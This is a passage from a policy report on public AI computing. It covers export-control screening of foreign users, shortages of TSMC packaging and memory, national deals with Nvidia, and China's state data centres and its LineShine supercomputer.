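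Research security rules, which aim to stop foreign governments from exploiting publicly funded research, address that gap. American funding agencies ask senior researchers to disclose foreign jobs and grants. Many NAIRR users hold federal grants and so have already made these disclosures. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also requires the agencies to exclude members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from research awards. These programs reward researchers for actions such as passing on unpublished work or hiding their links to a foreign government. In 2024, the Council of the European Union recommended that member states assess the risks of each collaboration without singling out particular countries.

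The Department of Energy's rules on foreign access go further, calling for closer review of people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its computing centres also check projects for export-controlled data or software. At Oak Ridge, users of the main machines must prove their identity before their security token will work. President Trump's order setting up the Genesis Mission requires common security standards for outside collaborators who use its computing, including compliance with export controls.

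Nuclear weapons laboratories have the strictest rules. Since April 2025, Congress has barred citizens of the same four countries from the non-public parts of these sites unless the department grants a waiver. This includes Los Alamos, which is to receive two of the department's new AI machines. The ban covers only physical entry, but the most sensitive computers there are cut off from outside networks.

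Companies need a different check. In Britain, an operator can use the public register to look up who controls more than a quarter of a company, but the entry may point to a holding company abroad. The operator would then have to ask for documents about the ultimate parent. An operator that admits only a few companies can manage this, but it would be slow for a programme that gives small amounts of computing time to hundreds of start-ups.

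Every applicant could declare where its organisation and any ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the operator need ask for proof only from those who want many chips. The software that assigns jobs on a supercomputer can already limit how many chips a group uses at once. Bristol could put all users from the relevant countries in one group and cap it below 760 chips. This should satisfy § 744.24 on the strictest reading of how to add up the chips, if the declarations are true and the machine is not part of a larger linked system.

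### Have restricted users misused public machines?

Public evidence of this is thin and mostly indirect. The largest official count comes from a December 2025 report by the House committee on China. The committee found more than 4,300 papers over two years on which scientists supported by the Energy Department had worked with Chinese institutions. About half involved institutions with ties to China's military or defence industry.

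The figures support the committee's complaint that the department checked collaborations poorly, but they don't measure misuse of computers. A paper may acknowledge a supercomputer that only its American authors used, and most research that leads to a published paper is open to everyone anyway. A stronger finding would need account records showing that a restricted institution ran its own jobs and what those jobs did.

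The evidence is more direct for commercial clouds. In August 2024 Reuters found procurement documents showing that at least 11 Chinese organisations, including universities, had sought restricted American chips or AI services through the cloud. One university spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on access to A100s and H100s. Even at $2 per chip per hour, that would have bought less computing than 760 H100s supply in a day. The purchases were apparently legal, and most university needs of this size would remain below the new threshold.

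Stolen accounts have caused more visible damage to public machines. In May 2020 operators closed ARCHER, then the United Kingdom's national supercomputer, and several machines in Germany and Switzerland after intruders used stolen login details. The security team of EGI, a European network for research computing, described two sets of attacks on academic data centres, one to mine cryptocurrency and the other for a purpose the team did not know. Neither a nationality test nor an ownership check would stop an intruder with a legitimate user's password and key. Two-step logins and monitoring for unusual jobs offer better protection without excluding anyone.

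### Security gains and the cost to science

The case for controlling large users is fairly strong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worries that computing at this scale could help develop weapons, run cyber-espionage or produce disinformation, and a government that blocks chip sales to China has little reason to let Chinese companies rent thousands of the same chips in a neighbouring country. BIS says it aims to bring remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. If the largest cloud companies comply, Chinese developers will have to spread their work over more suppliers, use Chinese chips or apply for licences.

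Applying the same control to public research machines would probably achieve little. A developer that wants to train a secret model is unlikely to choose a machine where it must describe the project to reviewers, wait for an allocation and leave its files with a university. Few academic projects use 760 chips at once. There is still a reason to include these machines, because a blanket exemption would invite companies to work through a willing university, and the largest new machines could supply the threshold amount many times over.

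A ban by nationality would do far more harm. According to MacroPolo, a former American think tank, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have since become American citizens, so a ban would not affect all of them, but it would exclude a large part of the workforce that public machines are supposed to help. A company with a Chinese parent could still gain access if it employed no Chinese nationals.

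Suspicion can also drive away people whom the rules allow to use a machine. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a federal campaign against Chinese espionage had led to several failed prosecutions. About 72 per cent of them did not feel safe as academic researchers. Respondents were self-selected and the survey was about prosecutions rather than computing, so it cannot predict the effect of a rule on who may log in. It suggests, however, that a government should make clear whom a restriction covers, which BIS has not yet done for universities.

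Operators may respond to that uncertainty by refusing anyone from the listed countries. Besides China and Russia, these include Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia, whose universities have very little computing of their own. A team in Beirut that wanted 20 chips for medical research would be far below the American threshold, but a cautious operator might still turn the team away because that is easier than getting legal advice.

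## How do chip shortages and sellers' priorities limit public programmes?

An export licence permits a sale, but the seller still needs chips to deliver and chooses which customers get them first. In 2026 a few manufacturing steps limited the world's output of AI chips, and large technology companies had reserved much of that output. Governments could still buy chips, but public laboratories with fixed budgets and slow tenders were at a disadvantage.

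### Where supply is tight

TSMC makes the processor for an Nvidia AI chip on a silicon wafer, then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, on a layer with fine wiring that carries data quickly between them. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. A shortage of processors, packaging capacity or memory delays the finished chip.

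TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes and its CoWoS lines were all in short supply in September 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations, and Amazon had recently obtained more capacity for its own AI chips. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. Even Nvidia could not get all it wanted that month. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, describes customers turning to other factories and packaging firms.

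TSMC is quickly expanding its CoWoS packaging output, which will reportedly reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, but the equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that new plants need three years to reach full output. It also reports that larger chips with more memory stacks slow the packaging machines, so some of the new capacity only offsets the chips' greater complexity.

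Public evidence on memory is more limited, but it also suggests a shortage. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already taken all its planned output for 2026, and HardverFokusz.hu reports that Dell expects a severe memory shortage until 2027.

TSMC was also considering raising the price of CoWoS packaging by 20 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. This would matter less to a public laboratory than its place in the queue. If packaging cost $1,000 for a chip that sells for $30,000, the increase would add $200, less than 1 per cent of the chip's price.

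### How sellers ration chips

Nvidia has to order wafers, packaging and memory many months before it delivers a chip. In late 2025 it had about $50 billion of such commitments to its suppliers. Customers that promise large purchases a year or two ahead make those commitments less risky, so Nvidia has good reason to favour them. In October 2025 it said it could foresee $500 billion of sales of its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin, through the end of 2026.

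A public laboratory can rarely order that early. It must first secure a budget, then publish its requirements, give companies time to bid and compare the offers under procurement law. EuroHPC invited tenders for JUPITER in January 2023, signed a contract that October and opened the machine in September 2025. The tender took nine of those 32 months, and building and installation took most of the rest. When JUPITER opened, Nvidia was already selling the newer Blackwell chips.

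Private companies can also do business far less formally than public bodies. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had said in an interview that Nvidia had no formal contract with TSMC, despite hundreds of billions of dollars of business over 30 years. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reports that this worries Nvidia's customers. A public body could not normally reserve chips without a formal contract, even if Nvidia offered to let it.

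### Public machines that came late or cost more

The clearest case of AI demand raising the price of a public machine is South Korea's new national supercomputer. In 2022 the government approved about 293 billion won for the machine, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI). Demand for graphics processors then surged, and from 2023 KISTI's tenders failed repeatedly because the budget could no longer buy a machine as fast as the institute wanted. The government raised the budget by about half, to some 448 billion won, and kept the target speed at 600 petaflops. HPE won the contract in 2025.

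The machine, called Hangang, finally appeared on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2026. It uses Nvidia GH200s and entered 12th, the highest of any newcomer, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

Other delays had different causes. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that American export controls on Nvidia chips held up Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Argonne National Laboratory expected its Aurora supercomputer in 2018, but Intel cancelled the chip planned for it and then had trouble making a replacement, so installation finished only in 2023. In 2024 Britain's new government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that its predecessor had not set aside the money. It revived the project a year later with up to £750 million.

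These cases don't show how common shortages are, but they are a reason not to blame every late machine on AI companies. A government that had fixed its budget and kept to its plan could still have waited an extra five years for Aurora.

### Did AI data centres take the supercomputers' chips?

Hangang was one of only 27 new machines on the November 2026 TOP500, or 5.4 per cent of the list. TOP500, which has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993, calls this turnover a historic low. The 500 machines' combined speed rose by 4.4 per cent in six months, to 19.57 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second), according to 翁. That is equivalent to about 9 per cent a year, whereas combined speed nearly doubled every year in the list's first two decades.

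The popular explanation is that AI data centres "soak up new hardware", as Shilov writes in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that the Top500 list's organisers similarly see growth moving to "AI factories", and from machines built for record speed to ones that handle large volumes of work for many users.

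KISTI's failed tenders support this explanation, but the number of new machines on the list is weak evidence for it. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and some run the test without submitting the result. The Next Platform (2025) cautions that the list leaves out much of the market for scientific computing. A fall in new entries could therefore reflect fewer submissions, fewer new machines, or both.

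Additions to the list also depend on when a few very large laboratories replace their machines. The November 2025 list had 45 new machines with a combined peak performance of 1.48 exaflops. The June 2025 list had added about twice as much capacity, and the November 2024 list nearly three times as much. The Next Platform attributes those larger additions to America's national laboratories replacing their systems. Some decline was likely afterwards, even with plentiful chips.

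Chip design also affects which machines make the TOP500 list. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need but AI mostly does not. Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, has a 64-bit peak of only about 1.2 trillion operations a second, against 67 trillion for the older H100. A machine needed 2.857 petaflops (2,857 trillion operations a second) to make the November list. Even at theoretical peak speed, that would take about 2,400 B300s but only 43 H100s. A university with 2,000 B300s, a large AI machine by academic standards, would therefore not qualify.

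AI has probably reduced turnover by raising prices and changing the design of new chips. To show that data centres took chips that laboratories would otherwise have bought, one would need records of failed bids and postponed deliveries from many countries. KISTI's history is good evidence for one country, South Korea.

### What government deals with Nvidia deliver

A government can try to avoid the queue by negotiating with Nvidia directly. In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea about 260,000 chips, which Nam breaks down as follows:

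| Recipient | Chips |
|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 |
| Samsung Electronics | 50,000 |
| SK Group | 50,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 |
| Government | 50,000 |

Companies thus get 81 per cent of the chips. The government is buying 35,000 of its 50,000 chips directly and obtaining the other 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center, a joint venture with private companies. The government also lends chips to companies developing national AI models, so universities and public bodies will use fewer than 50,000.

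By mid-November 2026 the government had secured computing power equal to about 21,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. This is equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, or about twice JUPITER's computing power. The government expected the rest by early 2027. Not all of the secured capacity was necessarily running. The vice-minister for science said that 10,000 chips, funded from a supplementary budget in 2025, were already in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026).

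Huang's resignation raised doubts about the rest. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that some would be lost. Korean officials met Nvidia the day after the resignation and said the company had reconfirmed the full 260,000. An industry official told Nam that verbal commitments might still need checking. When planning a programme, a government in this position should count only the chips it has under contract.

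The joint venture also shows that access to chips is not enough. Its first two tenders, in 2025, attracted no bids because companies disliked terms that gave the state a 51 per cent stake. After the government accepted a smaller share, a consortium led by Samsung SDS bid.

Governments have become important customers for Nvidia. National AI projects reportedly bring the company about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, and Meinhardt and colleagues found that Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries by June 2026. Nvidia offers these as complete data centres and says customers can set some of them up in 90 days. Its usual partners are national telecoms companies, which sell computing to businesses as well as the state. The number of chips announced for an AI factory is therefore a poor guide to how much computing researchers will get.

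### Serving American buyers first

Some members of Congress want to give American customers legal priority for advanced chips. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would require a company to offer these chips to American customers before it could get a licence to sell them to "countries of concern", chiefly China and other arms-embargoed states. The exporter would have to certify that it had no backlog of orders from American customers and that the sale would not delay deliveries to them.

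The Senate included the proposal in its annual defence bill in October 2025. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, supported it. Nvidia opposed it and said that it never deprived American customers to serve others. House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December. A month later BIS adopted much the same idea for sales of the H200 to China, so the principle is partly in force without the act.

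In December 2026 the House's new defence bill included three other chip export measures, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Any version of the GAIN AI Act still pending will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The act would not have put American buyers ahead of European or Japanese ones, but it would probably have done little for allies. Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips and plans to sell 65 to Americans, 20 to allies and 15 to China, while the Americans want 90. If the Americans can claim China's 15 first, they will take them all and still want ten more, so the allies stay at 20. Allies would gain only once American demand was met, which was still far off in 2026.

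An American university wouldn't automatically gain either. The act would give it priority over a buyer in Shanghai, but not over Amazon.

### Does limiting sales to China free chips for others?

Supporters of the controls argue that every chip China does not get is available to someone else. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, although the Chinese government then discouraged many purchases. Two million H200s would have about 25 times the combined capacity of the NAIRR pilot, Isambard-AI, JUPITER, ABCI 3.0 and India's public pool.

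Not all the capacity behind those orders would transfer to other chips. H200s and Blackwell chips come from closely related TSMC processes, so wafer capacity for one could largely have gone to the other. Rubin chips use a newer process, so giving up H200 sales would not free any wafers for them. It could free some memory and packaging capacity, as far as TSMC and the memory makers can adapt their lines. Chips that Nvidia has already made specially for China are even less useful to other buyers. When the United States restricted sales of one such chip, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and supply orders it no longer needed.

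Nvidia and other critics of the controls reply that losing Chinese revenue leaves less money for research and new capacity, which eventually hurts every buyer. This argument conflicts with the first one, because Nvidia loses much revenue only if it can't sell China's share of chips elsewhere, and in that case there was no shortage for the controls to relieve. The controls can relieve a shortage of one chip while reducing revenue from another, but they can't do both to a large extent for the same chip.

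Recent experience favours the supporters in the short run. China provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. The following year, American restrictions kept most of Nvidia's AI chips out of China, yet the company's total revenue rose by 65 per cent and its research spending also grew. The critics' argument would be stronger after the shortage ends, when Nvidia might feel the loss of a large market that Chinese competitors would have had years to fill.

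The freed chips help a public programme outside the United States only if it can get them. Sellers first supply customers with large orders already in the queue, and few public laboratories have such orders.

### What a public buyer can do

Joint procurement lets governments place larger orders. EuroHPC combined European and German money to buy JUPITER, a machine few member states would have paid for alone. But Europe still faced a long wait, so joint procurement seems more useful for sharing cost and expertise than for getting priority from sellers.

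A commitment covering several machines gives the seller more reason to plan ahead. According to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, the US Department of Energy has a $1 billion deal with AMD for two computers, starting with Lux. The second, Discovery, is due in 2028. Lux opened 13 months after the department announced it, later than AMD's target of early 2026 but in far less time than JUPITER took. The department gave up some control in return for speed. A department official told Reuters in 2025 that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and that both sides would share the computing power.

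Renting chips is usually quicker than buying them, because the provider has already placed its order. Within ten months of approving its programme, India had offers from companies for more than 18,000 chips. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a foreign provider's terms can change with politics. A long contract with a domestic provider reduces that risk, though the provider then has to obtain the chips.

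Buying from a second vendor gives a laboratory some bargaining power. AMD supplied the processors for Lux and for Frontier and El Capitan, two of the three fastest machines on the November list. Roach puts AMD's share of the TOP500 at over 40 per cent, while Nvidia said in June that its technology was in 81 per cent of the systems. The figures overlap because one machine can contain both companies' products. Nvidia's figure also counts networking equipment, which connected 376 of the 500 systems, so the figure greatly overstates Nvidia's share of the processors.

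AMD also depends on TSMC, so switching to AMD chips doesn't avoid the shortage. But AMD may get more of the available capacity. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). A laboratory that switches must also adapt programs written for Nvidia's software, which can take skilled staff months.

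Europe has tried to develop its own processor through SiPearl, a French company founded in 2019 with EU support. Its first chip, Rhea1, was originally due around 2022, but SiPearl sent the finished design to TSMC only in July 2025. JUPITER's main section opened that September with Nvidia chips, while a smaller section still lacked its Rhea1 chips. Rhea1 will not replace the Nvidia chips, because it is a general-purpose processor and much slower at training AI models.

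Japan has had more success with Fugaku, a supercomputer built from about 159,000 Fujitsu-designed processors, which was the world's fastest from 2020 to 2022. In November 2026 it still ranked third on a second test, which resembles many scientific programs more closely than the speed ranking's test does, according to Открытые системы. But TSMC made the processors, and Fugaku's successor will combine new Fujitsu chips with Nvidia graphics processors, largely to make it better at AI.

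South Korea may be best placed to avoid the shortage at TSMC. Samsung makes the newest chip from the Korean designer Rebellions and supplies its memory, so the chip needs neither TSMC's wafers nor its CoWoS packaging. Finding customers for Korean chips has been harder. The National AI Computing Center's original terms would have required Korean chips to provide half its computing by 2030, but the government dropped that requirement when it rewrote the terms to attract a bidder. The government has since agreed with Nvidia to connect Korean chips to Nvidia's systems through NVLink, a high-speed link between processors.

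## What has China's state computing system achieved under export controls?

China has gone further than any other country in replacing American chips in its public machines. The fastest computer on the TOP500 list belongs to a state supercomputing centre in Shenzhen and runs entirely on Chinese processors. However, many of the country's AI data centres are partly idle, while its leading AI companies want more Nvidia chips than they can get.

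### State data centres and the network between them

China has no single public compute programme comparable to NAIRR or EuroHPC. The central government sets plans and chooses locations, provinces and cities fund data centres, and state-owned telecoms companies own many of them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that these telecoms companies hold a third of the country's data centre capacity. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) puts state funding for AI data centres since 2021 at more than $100 billion, based on a review of government tenders.

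Much of the data centre construction follows a policy called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which the government launched in February 2022 to move data centres to western provinces with cheap energy. Inner Mongolia, in the north, attracts them for the same reason. Renewable electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) a kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), and data reaches Beijing within five milliseconds.

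China Daily also reports that the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier. If this figure counts 16-bit operations, as earlier official statistics did, it comes to

2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 million H100s.

This total includes private as well as public data centres and adds up the peak speeds of very different chips. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that officials plan a fourfold increase by 2030 and clusters of 100,000 AI chips.

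The government is linking the data centres into a national computing network. More than 70 high-capacity connections now run between the main hubs and other regions. A national platform with more than 10,000 business users lets customers find and rent computing from over 200 suppliers. The aim is to make computing as easy to use as a light switch, according to *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026). In June 2026 the government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years and finish a single grid by 2028, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the grid.

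Such a network can send a job to a data centre with free chips, which suits work that can wait or that needs only a few machines. It can't easily combine ten small data centres into one large one, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building.

### Who benefits from computing vouchers

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the vouchers several Chinese cities offered in 2024 covered 40 to 50 per cent of users' costs. Terms now vary more. Beijing issued its first computing vouchers in September 2026, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026). They cover up to 25 per cent of a contract, and only small technology companies and start-up teams can claim them. The supplier must have at least 300 petaflops of AI computing, about as much as 300 H100s, and the city encourages suppliers to use Chinese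 chips and software.

A district of Hangzhou subsidises computing at 60 per cent and credits the money directly to a company's Alibaba Cloud account, with no application form. *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵* (孟, 肖 and 涂, 2026) describes two recipients. One, which makes software for writing tenders, spends tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing and received its first credit, of just over 20,000 yuan (about $3,000), in October. The other makes video tools with a core team of eight, and computing accounts for nearly 90 per cent of its operating costs. These are success stories in a local newspaper, but they show why a small company would value the scheme.

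The sums are small by the standards of model training. The table shows how many hours on one H100 the maximum payment would buy, assuming $2 an hour. The Guangzhou figures come from Chen's *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (2026), and the Chongqing figure comes from 华龙网's *买算力最高补贴1000万元 重庆出台20条措施支持词元驱动数据产业* (2026).

| Scheme | Maximum payment | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 500,000 yuan a year | 37,000 |
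| Haizhu district, Guangzhou | 1.5 million yuan a year | 111,000 |
| Chongqing | 10 million yuan | 740,000 |

Beijing's largest voucher would have paid for about 1 per cent of DeepSeek V3's final training run, and Chongqing's for about 27 per cent. Yicai's *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴，推广发放“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”* (2026) reports that Shanghai also plans to subsidise private companies that rent computing power to train large models, but gives no amounts.

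Vouchers therefore do little for the companies at the frontier. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, by Everlyn and colleagues' count, so a payment of $1.5 million would not change their plans. They can still benefit as suppliers. In Hangzhou, the public money behind a start-up's credit goes to Alibaba, which develops some of China's best models.

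### The domestic chip requirement and cheap power

According to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, news organisations reported in August 2025 that the government had told data centre operators to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers. Under a stricter instruction that autumn, new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, two people told Reuters. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

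The sources did not name the authorities behind the order and did not know whether it applied to the whole country. It could apply very widely, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. One private company in the north-west had already suspended a project that was going to use Nvidia chips. The draft plan of June 2026 is slightly looser, since it would require Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology.

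Chinese chips are 30 to 50 per cent less energy-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity*. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) links the subsidies to the higher electricity costs faced by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, so this is one form of support that does reach leading developers.

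The largest discount, which halves the price of electricity, covers the whole difference in power costs. A chip that does 30 to 50 per cent less work per unit of electricity than an H20 needs 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same job. At half price, that electricity costs between 71 and 100 per cent of what an H20's would cost at full price. The discount does not reduce the price of the chips or the engineers' time needed to adapt software to them, and the local government bears the cost that the company avoids.

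### Permitted imports that China limits

The United States opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, but the Chinese government did not let companies buy them freely. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

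The Chinese government relaxed its position slightly that month. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese chips for running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026).

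James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences allow each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of these must stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Hong Kong lacks the power to run them. By November about 600,000 H200s were stored there awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited by Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stockpile would add about 27 per cent to the AI capacity that China reported in June.

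Mainland prices give some idea of how much companies want the chips. One source told Reuters that at the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

The reported approvals all went to private companies. State-funded centres have to use Chinese chips, while a few large developers may import some Nvidia chips for their hardest work.

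### LineShine

In June 2026 LineShine, a previously unlisted machine, took first place on the TOP500 ranking, the first Chinese computer to do so since TaihuLight in 2017. It belongs to the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which has been on the US Entity List since 2021. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops on the ranking's standard test and was still first in November. It has no graphics processors. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it uses the LX2, a Chinese-designed general-purpose processor with 304 cores, along with Chinese networking and a Chinese operating system.

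The machine's 13,789,440 cores correspond to 45,360 processors, each with a peak of about 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second. That is remarkable for a general-purpose chip and close to the H100's 67 trillion. LineShine also leads HPCG, the test that more closely resembles many scientific programs, with 22 petaflops against 17.4 for the American machine El Capitan.

Its result on a third test, HPL-MxP, is less impressive. The standard test solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem but lets the computer do most of the work with shorter, less precise numbers, then correct the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. Since AI models mostly use short numbers too, the test is a better guide to AI performance. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives the June results:

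| Machine | Standard test, exaflops | HPL-MxP, exaflops | Gain | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times | 42.2 |
| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times | 29.7 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 times | 15.8 |

LineShine came fourth, behind three American machines and almost exactly level with JUPITER, which is less than half as fast on the standard test. JUPITER also uses far less power, although the table's power figures are for the standard test and may differ on the test where the two machines nearly tied.

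The rankings differ because AI chips have special circuits that multiply blocks of short numbers very quickly. An H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones. A processor without such circuits can split each 64-bit unit to handle four 16-bit numbers at once, which makes it at most four times as fast. LineShine's 3.6-fold gain fits this explanation, and TOP500 also attributes the modest result to a lack of special low-precision hardware.

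A more extreme example is SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, which uses Nvidia's B200 chips. It has a sixteenth of LineShine's speed on the standard test but over 40 per cent of LineShine's speed on HPL-MxP.

Harold (2026), in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, concludes that American controls failed to stop China building a supercomputer, but have so far stopped it building an AI supercomputer. The first claim is right, but the second goes too far. LineShine's score reflects a design for science and is weak evidence about the AI machines that China builds separately. Huawei, for example, reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend AI chips. The lack of graphics processors in LineShine also does not prove that the centre had no choice, since Japan could buy any chip it wanted and still built Fugaku without graphics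 processors.

LineShine's self-sufficiency is also hard to judge. Harold identifies Huawei as the maker of the LX2, but the TOP500 entry lists neither the company nor the factory. The processor may well depend on foreign manufacturing equipment that China bought before controls tightened. LineShine's sudden debut on the TOP500 is also misleading, because China had stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after a series of Entity List additions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. A Chinese team won a major supercomputing prize that year for work on a new Sunway machine that never appeared on the list.

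### Empty data centres and a shortage of chips

*全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that China had more than 500 AI data centres in mid-2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. It cites a government research institute's estimate that in 2025 data centres offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. An institute belonging to the server maker Inspur estimates average use at about 30 per cent.

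These numbers probably don't cover the whole country. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours. Even if each were as fast as an H100, they would provide only 430 exaflops, little more than half of the roughly 790 exaflops that official growth figures imply for mid-2025. The count may therefore leave out many of the busiest machines, such as those that large technology companies run for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost no chips in its cloud servers are idle.

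"Use" can also mean several things. A data centre may have filled its racks with chips but not found customers, or a customer may have reserved chips but be running little on them. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, argues in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that operators should measure each of these separately. Inspur's 30 per cent is not much worse than the 40 per cent common in a well-run training job if it measures the arithmetic done as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed, but if it measures hours in use, the chips are idle most of the time.

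There is better evidence of waste at particular sites. 赛格大道 reports that a computing park in western China had filled less than a fifth of the racks in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips, and was losing tens of millions of yuan a year. But the racks could have been empty because the park lacked customers or because it lacked chips.

Local politics explains some of the overbuilding. Officials have targets for investment, racks and petaflops, while companies care about the cost of running their models and how many chips are in use. In 2024 local bodies issued 458 tenders related to AI data centres, and one rural county in Shandong alone planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties winning projects from major cities amid fears of overbuilding. Everlyn and colleagues also point to the industry's history, because Chinese operators first built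 for many small customers and AI companies want very large sites.

Other capacity is in the wrong place or of the wrong type. Zheng notes that regions with cheap power lack customers, and that training needs large clusters while running a model may take only a few chips. The national network could help with the location problem by sending suitable jobs west, but it can do much less about capacity of the wrong type.

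Software makes some Chinese chips hard to use even where they are plentiful. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) lists software compatibility among the reasons why low- and mid-range capacity goes unused while advanced capacity is short. Users have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's software, as they would when switching to AMD, and must do so again for each Chinese maker's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, had repeated technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training. Huawei's success with its own model suggests that the problems can be solved, but few customers know the chips as well as Huawei does.

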